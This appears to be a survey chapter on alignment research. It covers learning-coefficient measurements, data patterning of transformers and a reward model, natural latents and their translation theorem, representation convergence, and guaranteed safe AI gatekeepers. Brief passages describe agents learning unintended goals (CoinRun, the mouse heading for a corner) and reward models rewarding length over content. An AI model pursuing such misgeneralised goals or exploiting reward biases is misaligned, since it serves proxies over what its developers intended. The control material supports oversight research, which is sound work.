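Ji and colleagues, computer scientists at UCLA, carried out the most demanding test of the estimates in a large model. They tested whether the loss most tightly constrains the parameters of the components that matter most for a task. They chose a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and the task of predicting the right closing bracket. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit for the task without using any geometry. Erasing the circuit's record of which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas erasing random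 information of the same size left it at about 60%. They then measured the geometry of every component at 154 checkpoints.

The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring versions of the same solution. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this produced estimates that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues solved the problem by accepting only samples that hardly changed the predictions. Within that region, ordinary curvature explained almost all of the estimate, and at a typical setting, correcting for more complicated geometry changed it by 0.032%. The estimate kept growing as the researchers made the sampler sensitive to weaker curvature, because the model had curvatures of every size, with no clear gap separating the directions that mattered from the rest.

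This is awkward for singular learning theory, whose main advantage over classical statistics is that it can handle solutions where curvature is misleading. The exact LLC is defined in the limit of vanishingly small errors, so the result doesn't contradict any theorem. But it suggests that measurements of this model at practical scales mostly reflect curvature, which simpler tools can measure.

The evidence that a component's geometry matches its importance was mixed. In the finished model, ranking the components by LLC and by the effect of switching them off gave fairly similar orders (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. They also tested whether a component's total curvature and its importance changed at the same points in training. The typical correlation was 0.51,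 but it was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own importance with the median for the whole model, so most of the match came from a trend that all the components shared.

Another version of the LLC estimate, which counts the directions the loss constrains, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). As circuit components became more important, they mostly had larger effects along directions that already mattered, so the count didn't rise. Ji and colleagues got the best results from a much simpler measure, how quickly the predictions changed when they scaled a component's output slightly. It tracked the effect of switching the component off almost perfectly (0.97).

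The standard sampler's estimates partly followed the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unmatched bracket was (0.46), which none of the local measures detected. The study covers only one model and one artificial task, which the model performs with 59.5% accuracy. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a rise in an LLC estimate shows when a particular ability forms in a large model.

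### Choosing data to produce a structure

Patterning reverses the susceptibility calculation. If a small change dh in the data produces a change dμ = χ dh in the network's measured properties, researchers can choose the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that would produce it. They then train a new model on the altered data.

In its first experiment, *Patterning* targets the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter transformer. The researchers multiplied the weight of the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting. They correctly predicted that more weight would make the circuit form sooner and that removing the tokens would delay or prevent it. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, those with fourfold weighting often had three, and those with zero weighting developed almost none.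 However, the researchers tested only weightings based on susceptibilities. The relevant tokens mostly belong to repeated sequences, so simply giving extra weight to repetition might have worked as well.

The second experiment is closer to alignment, because its training data is ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of parenthesis. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

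Since both rules have equal loss, the LLC should determine which one a model learns, so the researchers looked for training examples that would raise it more for one rule than for the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful types of string, both of which the two rules classify the same way. One type was correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. The other had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but, read from left to right, had too many closing ones for more of its length than it had too many opening ones. The researchers added more of one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 models on each dataset.

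| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | Favour counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | Favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both interventions moved training in the intended direction. With the first, all 100 models learned to count. As predicted, it raised the LLCs of models that checked nesting and barely affected those of models that counted. The second lowered the LLC of both rules, although it was predicted to raise the LLC of counting. Nesting still gained an advantage because its LLC fell more. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method based on very small changes.

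This is the best evidence so far that the theory can help researchers choose which of two rules a network learns, although it predicted only the direction of each shift, not its size. Before the researchers could calculate which data to add, they needed trained networks that had learned each rule, and they identified these by testing them on the omitted strings.

### Patterning a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger model and a practical problem. A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores as rewards when they train a language model. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. The answer marked as better is often longer or has more elaborate formatting, so reward models tend to give higher scores for length and formatting even when these don't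 improve the answer.

Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2, on 74,508 such pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has three groups of tests. In the Easy group the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal group the styles match, and in the Hard group the wrong answer is more elaborate. The original model scored 87.6% on Easy but only 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

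They calculated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the loss in each group. They then chose weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, and trained a new model. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs, with RewardBench 2 as a separate benchmark. The detailed target sets a separate goal for each of five types of task.

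| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal didn't improve, so the new model depended less on style but was no better at judging content. The results also varied by task. On chat questions, the bias almost disappeared, with accuracy of 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. On computer code, the scores barely changed. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a good model should answer, accuracy on Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

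Wang and colleagues traced this collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The calculation had reduced the weight of these pairs because the preferred answers were long. When they restored the normal weight and retrained, the fall on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. The detailed target also avoided most of the damage, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

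They compared patterning with two simpler methods. Weighting pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than patterning did. The other method, SteerRM, suppresses a reward model's internal formatting features while it runs, without retraining. Its best published gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version that used examples from RM-Bench, though on different reward models. Patterning is therefore competitive but requires a lot of computation. Computing the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

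Developers can compute the weights once and reuse them on other models. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In a model from Meta's Llama family, they raised it by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM. Collecting more data works better than any of these methods if a developer can afford it. One 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40 million pairs scores 93.5% on Hard.

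Several choices make the results look better than they would in a fully independent test. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and the strength of the intervention. They also acknowledge that the intervention was far too large for the theory's approximation, which assumes tiny changes in the data. The calculation supplied a direction, but only experiments showed that going so far in that direction would help. The result is useful engineering, but it doesn't confirm a quantitative prediction of singular learning theory.

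In both patterning papers, the researchers trained the models themselves. Wang and colleagues work at Resolution, whose founders admit that nonprofits like theirs have not yet affected frontier AI development. By that account, no developer has changed how it trains a frontier model because of a measured local learning coefficient (LLC) or susceptibility.

### What the theory can say about an agent's goal

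*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tests the extension of the free energy formula to agents. A neural network with 15 convolutional layers, a type often used for images, controlled a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for getting there sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

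The paper's two qualitative predictions, that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each step, both came true. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The standard deviations in the later two phases were large, at 47 and 85. During the last phase the LLC slowly fell again while the behaviour stayed the same, which the paper attributes to the network representing the same policy more simply.

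The formula could in principle also predict when the policy changes. If the corner policy had 0.1 more regret than the cheese policy, LLCs of 126 and 329 would put the change at about 20,000 episodes for a Bayesian learner. But nobody knows how to convert that number into steps of ordinary training. The theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best possible average from its starting point. This holds on the grid, where every move has a fixed result, but not in a game where luck can raise a player's score above that average.

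The researchers identified the phases by watching what trained agents did and measured the agents' LLCs afterwards, so the theory didn't predict that the mouse would head for the corner. It comes closest to predicting a goal when the cheese is always in the corner during training. The corner policy and the cheese policy then earn the same reward, so the LLC should again determine which one the agent learns. The measured values imply the corner policy, and earlier experiments had already shown that agents trained this way go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The agreement is encouraging, but the LLCs came from training with a mixture of cheese positions and could be different when the cheese never moves.

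## Natural abstractions and the theorem on translating concepts

In the cheese experiment, the researchers could describe both of the mouse's possible goals in familiar terms, but a general-purpose assistant may represent its goals in concepts that people lack. Researchers in the natural abstractions programme are trying to work out when the concepts inside a learned model must match human ones.

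### Why goals depend on concepts

A developer who wants an AI system to avoid harming people relies on the concepts "harm" and "person", which nobody has defined in terms of pixels or particles. Wentworth, who works with David Lorell, has long argued that human values concern latent variables, the unobserved quantities people use to explain what they observe. For example, you infer a friend's mood from their face and voice. To give an AI a goal stated in such terms, developers would have to find the matching variables in the AI's model of the world.

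*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything observable and still have completely different internal variables. An AI might therefore not use any human concepts, and checking its predictions can't show that it does.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that concepts nevertheless tend to match. It combines three claims:

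1. Most physical systems have compact summaries that contain everything about them that matters far away.
2. A wide variety of learners find approximately the same summaries.
3. People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

A gas in a sealed box has an enormous number of molecules, but a person across the room needs only a few quantities, such as its temperature, to predict how the gas will affect them. Any of the claims could be false while the others are true. Gases might have compact summaries while human relationships don't, or AI systems might agree with one another on concepts that no person has.

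Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a new word from a few examples. That is too little information to pick out one meaning from every possible grouping of things, so the children must already have a short list of candidates. They also note that researchers have found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and that people can often merge two networks into one that works. Merging is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people usually merge models that started as copies of the same network.

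### Two earlier theorems

Wentworth first approached abstraction through information that survives at a distance, a topic discussed in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). His Telephone theorem, named after the children's game of passing a whispered message along a line, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can be lost but never regained. According to the theorem, in the limit of a very long chain, all the surviving information is in quantities that pass unchanged from one variable to the next.

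For example, suppose every message contains two bits. The chain always copies one correctly and has a 1% chance of flipping the other at each step. After 500 steps, the unreliable bit's correlation with its original value is about 0.00004, while the reliable bit is intact. Only the reliable bit could be part of a summary that is useful far along the chain.

The other early result generalises a classical theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. For data from a bell curve, the count, the sum and the sum of squares contain all the information in the data about the curve, whether there are ten data points or a million. The classical theorem says, roughly, that only distributions in the exponential family allow a summary that stays this small as independent data accumulate. Wentworth extended it to data that are not all independent. According to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*,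 he wanted to show that natural abstractions have this exponential form.

Wentworth had argued for both theorems informally. In a long review with Erik Jenner, *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), Lawrence Chan later proved the Telephone theorem and Leon Lang proved the other. The theorems describe which summaries exist, but they don't compare the concepts of two learners. Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents to make that comparison.

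### What makes a latent natural

A latent variable Λ is natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. If two newspapers print the same football score and otherwise share nothing, the score is a natural latent over them. A reader can learn the score from either paper, and a reader who already knows it learns nothing more about one paper by reading the other.

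Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If you don't know the bias, 400 heads in the first half should lead you to expect about 400 in the second. If you do know it, the first half adds nothing to your prediction, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the proportion of heads in either half gives the bias to within about 0.02. For a nearly fair coin, the typical error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022.

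Two other latents for the same coin each meet only one of the conditions. A full record of the first 500 flips makes the halves independent, since it already contains everything in X₁, but nobody could reconstruct that record from the last 500 flips, so redundancy fails. Either half will usually reveal which side the coin favours, but knowing that side doesn't make the halves independent. Someone who knows the coin favours heads should still expect more heads in the second half after seeing 450 heads in the first than after seeing 260.

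The bias is a natural latent only because the parts are large. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so if each of 1,000 flips is treated as a separate part, the bias is far from redundant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations into a few large parts, which also gives better error bounds. In a gas, the parts would be chunks large enough to estimate the temperature from any one of them, and far enough apart that their molecules are otherwise unrelated.

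### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob. For alignment, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. The two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has latent variables that make X₁ and X₂ independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

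Suppose Alice's latent Λᴬ is natural. By redundancy, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, then Alice's determines Bob's by the same argument, and each is a relabelling of the other.

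For the converse, suppose Alice's latent must be a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ makes X₁ and X₂ independent in the same trivial way as the record of the first 500 flips, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

The converse also shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. If he keeps only raw recordings of X₁, Alice's concept is still a function of those recordings, even though he has never formed the concept. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latents contain the information, but not that he represents the concept separately, that anyone could compute the translation in practice, or that his decisions depend on the concept.

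Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that learners will form the concept itself. Any latent that makes the parts independent must contain at least as much information as a natural latent. A system that can pass only limited information between parts of its model would therefore benefit from passing on the natural latent and little else. This seems plausible for neural networks, since training pushes them to predict well with limited resources, but it isn't a theorem about training.

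The other assumptions could also fail. A much more capable AI might predict X₁ and X₂ differently from a person, though the theorem requires the two to agree only about these parts. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually take the parts to be regions separated in space or time, which is easier to agree on than a division into people, firms or promises.

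### Why the theorem has to allow errors

An exact natural latent requires some quantity computed from X₁ to equal a quantity computed from X₂ with probability 1. Even the coin fails this test, because a coin with a slight bias towards heads can produce 500 tails in a row. Most real systems fail it too, so a theorem about exact natural latents would have almost no applications.

The approximate version measures errors in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty that remains about a latent after seeing only one of the parts. If one latent satisfies mediation to within ε_med, and another satisfies redundancy to within ε_red, then the first determines the second with a remaining uncertainty of at most

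ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 coin flips when every bias is equally likely beforehand. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Given the exact bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is zero, and the bias must determine the first batch's more common side to within about 0.12 bits, which is comparable to being 98% sure. Any other latent that makes the batches independent must determine that side to within the same margin, however strange the theory behind it.

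The favoured side isn't a good natural latent, though. By a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. Knowing which side was more common in the first batch accounts for less than one bit, so ε_med is about 2.9 bits. Recording which of ten equal ranges contains the proportion of heads reduces ε_med to about 1 bit but raises the redundancy error to about 0.4 bits, because an estimate near the boundary between two ranges could fall in either. Finer ranges leave less shared information unexplained but are harder to recover, so even this textbook example satisfies the conditions only moderately well.

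### A theorem that was wrong

This difficulty led Wentworth and Lorell to use two definitions. With a deterministic natural latent, the kind described so far, you can work out the latent's value from either part alone. With a stochastic natural latent, once you have seen one part, you learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The coin's exact bias can't be a deterministic natural latent, since no finite number of flips reveals all its decimal places. But it comes close to being a stochastic one, because doubling the number of flips adds only about half a bit of information about the bias.

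Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic ones give a cleaner translation theorem. In the online introduction to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call their earlier paper on the stochastic version mediocre, mainly because its guarantees had confusing caveats. They wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with similar errors. In August 2025 they published what they believed was a proof, with the deterministic latent's errors at most nine times larger.

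The proof relied on another result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling means discarding a latent's value and drawing a new one using only the information in X₁. According to the result, if the old latent was approximately redundant, the new one would be too. About two months later, two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, disproved this. They first found an example in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then examples in which it grew without limit.

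The mistake was in an approximation. The proof measured errors by KL divergence, which is how much worse predictions are on average when they use the wrong probability distribution. It shrank all the errors towards zero and then treated KL divergence as an ordinary squared distance. That is valid only if the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.0001 and 0.0002 makes the difference tiny but leaves one probability twice the other. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. After checking the new ones, they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

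On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a corrected result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It uses a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 1 bit, and proves that each of the resampled latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell wasn't sure this was the right measure. A reader argued that KL divergence is the natural choice for the theory because it measures how much worse a learner predicts when its model is wrong.

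The larger theorem about stochastic and deterministic latents remained withdrawn for about a year. In 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, based on KL divergence, that he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It limits the total deterministic error to 1,771 times the total stochastic error, and other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96. For the coin, whose exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, the limit is now about 96 bits, far more than the 3.9 bits that the two batches share. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the theorem useful in many more cases.

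The translation theorem still holds because it assumes a deterministic latent and doesn't use resampling. The failed proof would have made the theorem more widely applicable by showing that anyone who found a stochastic latent could replace it with a deterministic one.

### Condensation

The researcher Sam Eisenstat proposed a rival theory, condensation, in 2025. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, uses the example of an information desk to explain it in *Condensation*. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize how much text the clerk has to fetch. Ordinary compression would make the whole collection as short as possible, even if the clerk had to decode all of it to answer one question.

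Suppose the answers to two questions, A and B, take 10 pages each, and 4 of those pages are the same for both. The table gives the number of pages the clerk fetches.

| Arrangement | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A shared notebook, plus one for each question | 10 | 10 | 16 |

The shared notebook is best or tied for best in every column, and no arrangement could do better, because the clerk must fetch at least as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls an arrangement that reaches this limit for every set of questions a perfect condensation. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the questions are the variables they help to explain. A notebook adds to the total only the information missing from the more widely tagged notebooks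 that the clerk fetches with it. For example, a book on fluid mechanics doesn't need to repeat what is in the book on differential equations.

Eisenstat proved an agreement theorem about two condensations of the same variables. If both are perfect, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other, together with the latents above that match, which have all its tags and at least one more. If they are only nearly perfect, some of the information may be in neighbouring latents instead, and the theorem limits how much.

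A natural latent over a set of variables gives a simple condensation with one shared notebook, and the agreement theorem then implies that two natural latents over the same variables determine each other. Condensation also covers concepts that only some of the variables share. If points on a map form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups, a condensation can have a latent for the position of each cluster, one for the position of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. A natural latent over all the points would leave out the positions of the individual clusters.

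This makes condensation a better description of human knowledge, in which general concepts help to define more specific ones. But perfect condensation is just as rare as an exact natural latent, because any single variable must reveal every latent that helps to explain it. Condensation also takes its questions as given. Two learners with different questions may organise the same world differently, and the theorem doesn't specify which questions apply to a neural network.

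### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, as evidence that different networks form similar concepts. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Huh and colleagues argued that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text. They suggested that the models were approaching a shared statistical picture of the reality behind the data.

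Huh and colleagues mainly measure how far two models agree on which items are similar. They give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they find the ten others whose representations are closest to it in each model, and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. With 1,000 items, chance alone would give a score of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the best scores were only about 0.16. The researchers left open whether this counted as strong agreement.

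Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network larger can raise such scores even if it has become no more similar to the others. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, but two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best match will be higher by luck alone. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and checking how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled data.

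After this correction, models were still similar in which items were neighbours. But measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, such as centred kernel alignment, no longer showed most of the apparent convergence. The distances between neighbours also differed across models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhood relationships, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

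Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. They show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in centred kernel alignment, so the lack of a trend doesn't rule out global convergence. They also rank the standards of agreement by strength. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The original hypothesis was that models converge by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it met one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

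The evidence for some convergence is good, but researchers disagree about how much there is and what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations and recommends tests based on what a model can do with its representations.

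One such test is model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends it, alongside neighbour overlap, as a rigorous test for networks that predict the effects of actions. These networks matter more for alignment than image classifiers, because an agent has to predict the effects of its actions.

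Wentworth's hypothesis also requires the shared concepts to be human ones. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes a testable prediction from this idea that if brains and models approach the same representation of reality, the factors that bring models closer to one another, such as size and competence, should also bring them closer to recordings of brain activity. Such a match would support the hypothesis, but brain recordings are too coarse to show that a model has the concept of a promise or of consent.

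None of these measures tests for natural latents. Two networks could give every input the same nearest neighbours without containing any variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy. These experiments therefore support the claim that learners converge, but they do not show that Wentworth and Lorell's explanation is correct.

### Do models agree only because they share human data?

Today's networks learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. Critics argue that the networks have converged on a human-scale view of the world, filtered through human instruments, languages and interests. A system that learned from chemical sensors or financial transactions might converge with others of its kind on very different concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the related argument that an abstraction's usefulness depends on the observer as well as on the world.

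Some theoretical evidence suggests that convergence doesn't require identical data. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about two deep linear networks of a certain type, which can differ in width, depth and training data. If both learn by gradient descent on small random batches, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training process. But the proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail, and real networks are not linear.

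The objection is strongest against the claim that the world itself determines which concepts a learner forms. It matters less to a developer who only wants current models to understand human concepts, since models that learned those concepts from shared data would still understand them. It would matter more if a system began to learn mainly from its own experiments or from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. The match between its concepts and human ones may then fade if human data produced it, but should last if the structure of the world did. To find out which did, researchers would need to compare models whose data have as little human selection in common as possible. Comparing language models with image classifiers is a poor test, because people wrote the captions, took the pictures and decided what was worth recording.

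### Criticism of the programme

Chan, Lang and Jenner took the hypothesis seriously but doubted that Wentworth's theory was a good way to investigate it. Almost two years after he had announced a project to test it, they were still waiting for major experiments. They also found that several of his central claims lacked theoretical support. Another reviewer, who had studied the work the year before, thought Wentworth had good intuitions but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection.

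Wentworth accepted much of the criticism that his claims lacked support. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that a quantity conserved across many parts of a system would be simple enough to serve as a compact summary, and he agreed that this might not be true in general. He defended the lack of rigour by arguing that researchers who don't yet know the right formalism should sketch their ideas at the level they do understand. The failed resampling proof is some evidence for the critics, since its authors had seen counterexamples and still built further results on the theorem. However, they published enough detail of their reasoning for outsiders to find the error within about two months, and they corrected it openly.

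The lack of experiments is a more serious problem. The convergence studies come mostly from outside the programme, which has an estimated one to ten full-time researchers, according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*. A direct test would be to look for variables inside a trained network that satisfy mediation and redundancy, and check whether they match human concepts better than other variables do.

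Such a test requires a method for finding natural latents that nobody has identified in advance. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes one that works in principle. The method redraws every variable at the same time, each from its distribution given the original values of all the others. For 1,000 coin flips, it redraws each flip using the proportion of heads among the other 999. The new sequence keeps the information about the coin's bias, because it has about the same proportion of heads as the old one, but it loses the results of the individual flips, because the order is random.

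However, the output is still 1,000 flips, so someone has to extract a compact variable from it, such as the bias, and recognise what that variable means. The method also needs the probability distribution of each variable given all the others. A language model provides probabilities for the next word, but its internal activity isn't divided into variables, so researchers would have to choose them before they could test anything. There is no established way to list a large network's natural latents.

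Even a complete list of natural latents would not identify human values. A natural latent could help developers locate the concept "person" in an AI's model, but people also disagree about how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or freedom against safety. These priorities are facts about the people who hold them, so the theory could apply to them only if different parts of human behaviour revealed the same underlying values, but people often say one thing and do another.

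Wentworth's view that values are functions of latent variables offers a partial answer, because developers must be able to refer to people, suffering or consent before they can specify how much each matters. They might also begin with a narrower goal, such as "keep this patient's temperature between 36 and 38 degrees", which depends on concepts that are much easier to define. But an AI can understand a concept perfectly without pursuing it as a goal. In CoinRun, an agent that recognised every coin could still have learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

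## Guaranteed safe AI and its three components

Guaranteed safe AI aims to make a system safe whatever goal it has learned. The scheme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, does not require anyone to understand the network. The network can use any method to produce a plan, a program or a controller for a machine, but its output takes effect only if a proof shows that the output keeps the risk of harm below a stated bound in a mathematical model of the surroundings.

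This is a weaker requirement than alignment. An agent that had learned to run right instead of fetching the coin would pass the check as long as running right did no harm. In return, the proof doesn't depend on the agent's training or internal workings.

### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide. The lowest option has no explicit model, and developers rely on whatever the training data contained. A trained simulator ranks higher, although people can't read its assumptions. A model of causes and probabilities that experts can audit ranks above that, even if machine learning produced the first draft. A model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still.

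A model can be sound without being exact. A sound overapproximation allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 without giving its exact value, which is enough if the danger starts at 60. Where even the probabilities are unknown, a model can use sets of distributions, as infra-Bayesianism does.

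Useful models often lack this property. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but there was no proven limit on its error.

The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The options range from no specification to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Supporters mostly aim for something in between, such as a list of states that the system must not enter. A specification can also allow some probability of harm. Agustín Martínez Suñe pointed this out when a critic wrote that the approach promised a failure rate of zero, and said that the approach doesn't rely on one.

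The verifier checks that the output meets the specification, according to the world model. Weak verifiers run tests. Stronger ones estimate the probability of harm by sampling, with an error that provably shrinks as the number of samples grows. The strongest produce a proof certificate.

Checking a certificate can be much easier than finding it. Suppose an accident would require x + y to be at least 5, but the model limits x and y to at most 2 each. Adding the two limits gives x + y ≤ 4, so the accident can't happen. With thousands of such inequalities, a computer may need a long time to find what to multiply each one by before adding them, but anyone can check the result by doing the arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses lists of these multipliers as certificates, which a program checks with exact arithmetic. Users don't have to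 trust the software that found the multipliers, and they wouldn't have to even if it were a powerful AI.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world and blocks any output that lacks a valid certificate. In one design that Ammann describes, the gatekeeper checks that after the AI's next step or two, a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe.

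Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 100 metres away and the AI's next action is to hold its speed for one second, 80 metres will remain, so the gatekeeper permits it. If the wall is 55 metres away, only 35 metres would remain, so the gatekeeper switches to the backup controller immediately. This check requires a reliable model of braking, but not an explanation of the AI's choice.

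For longer tasks, operators could certify a system for a fixed period and shut it down at the end unless they have certified it again. A shorter period makes the guarantee easier to prove but leaves less time to prove the next one.

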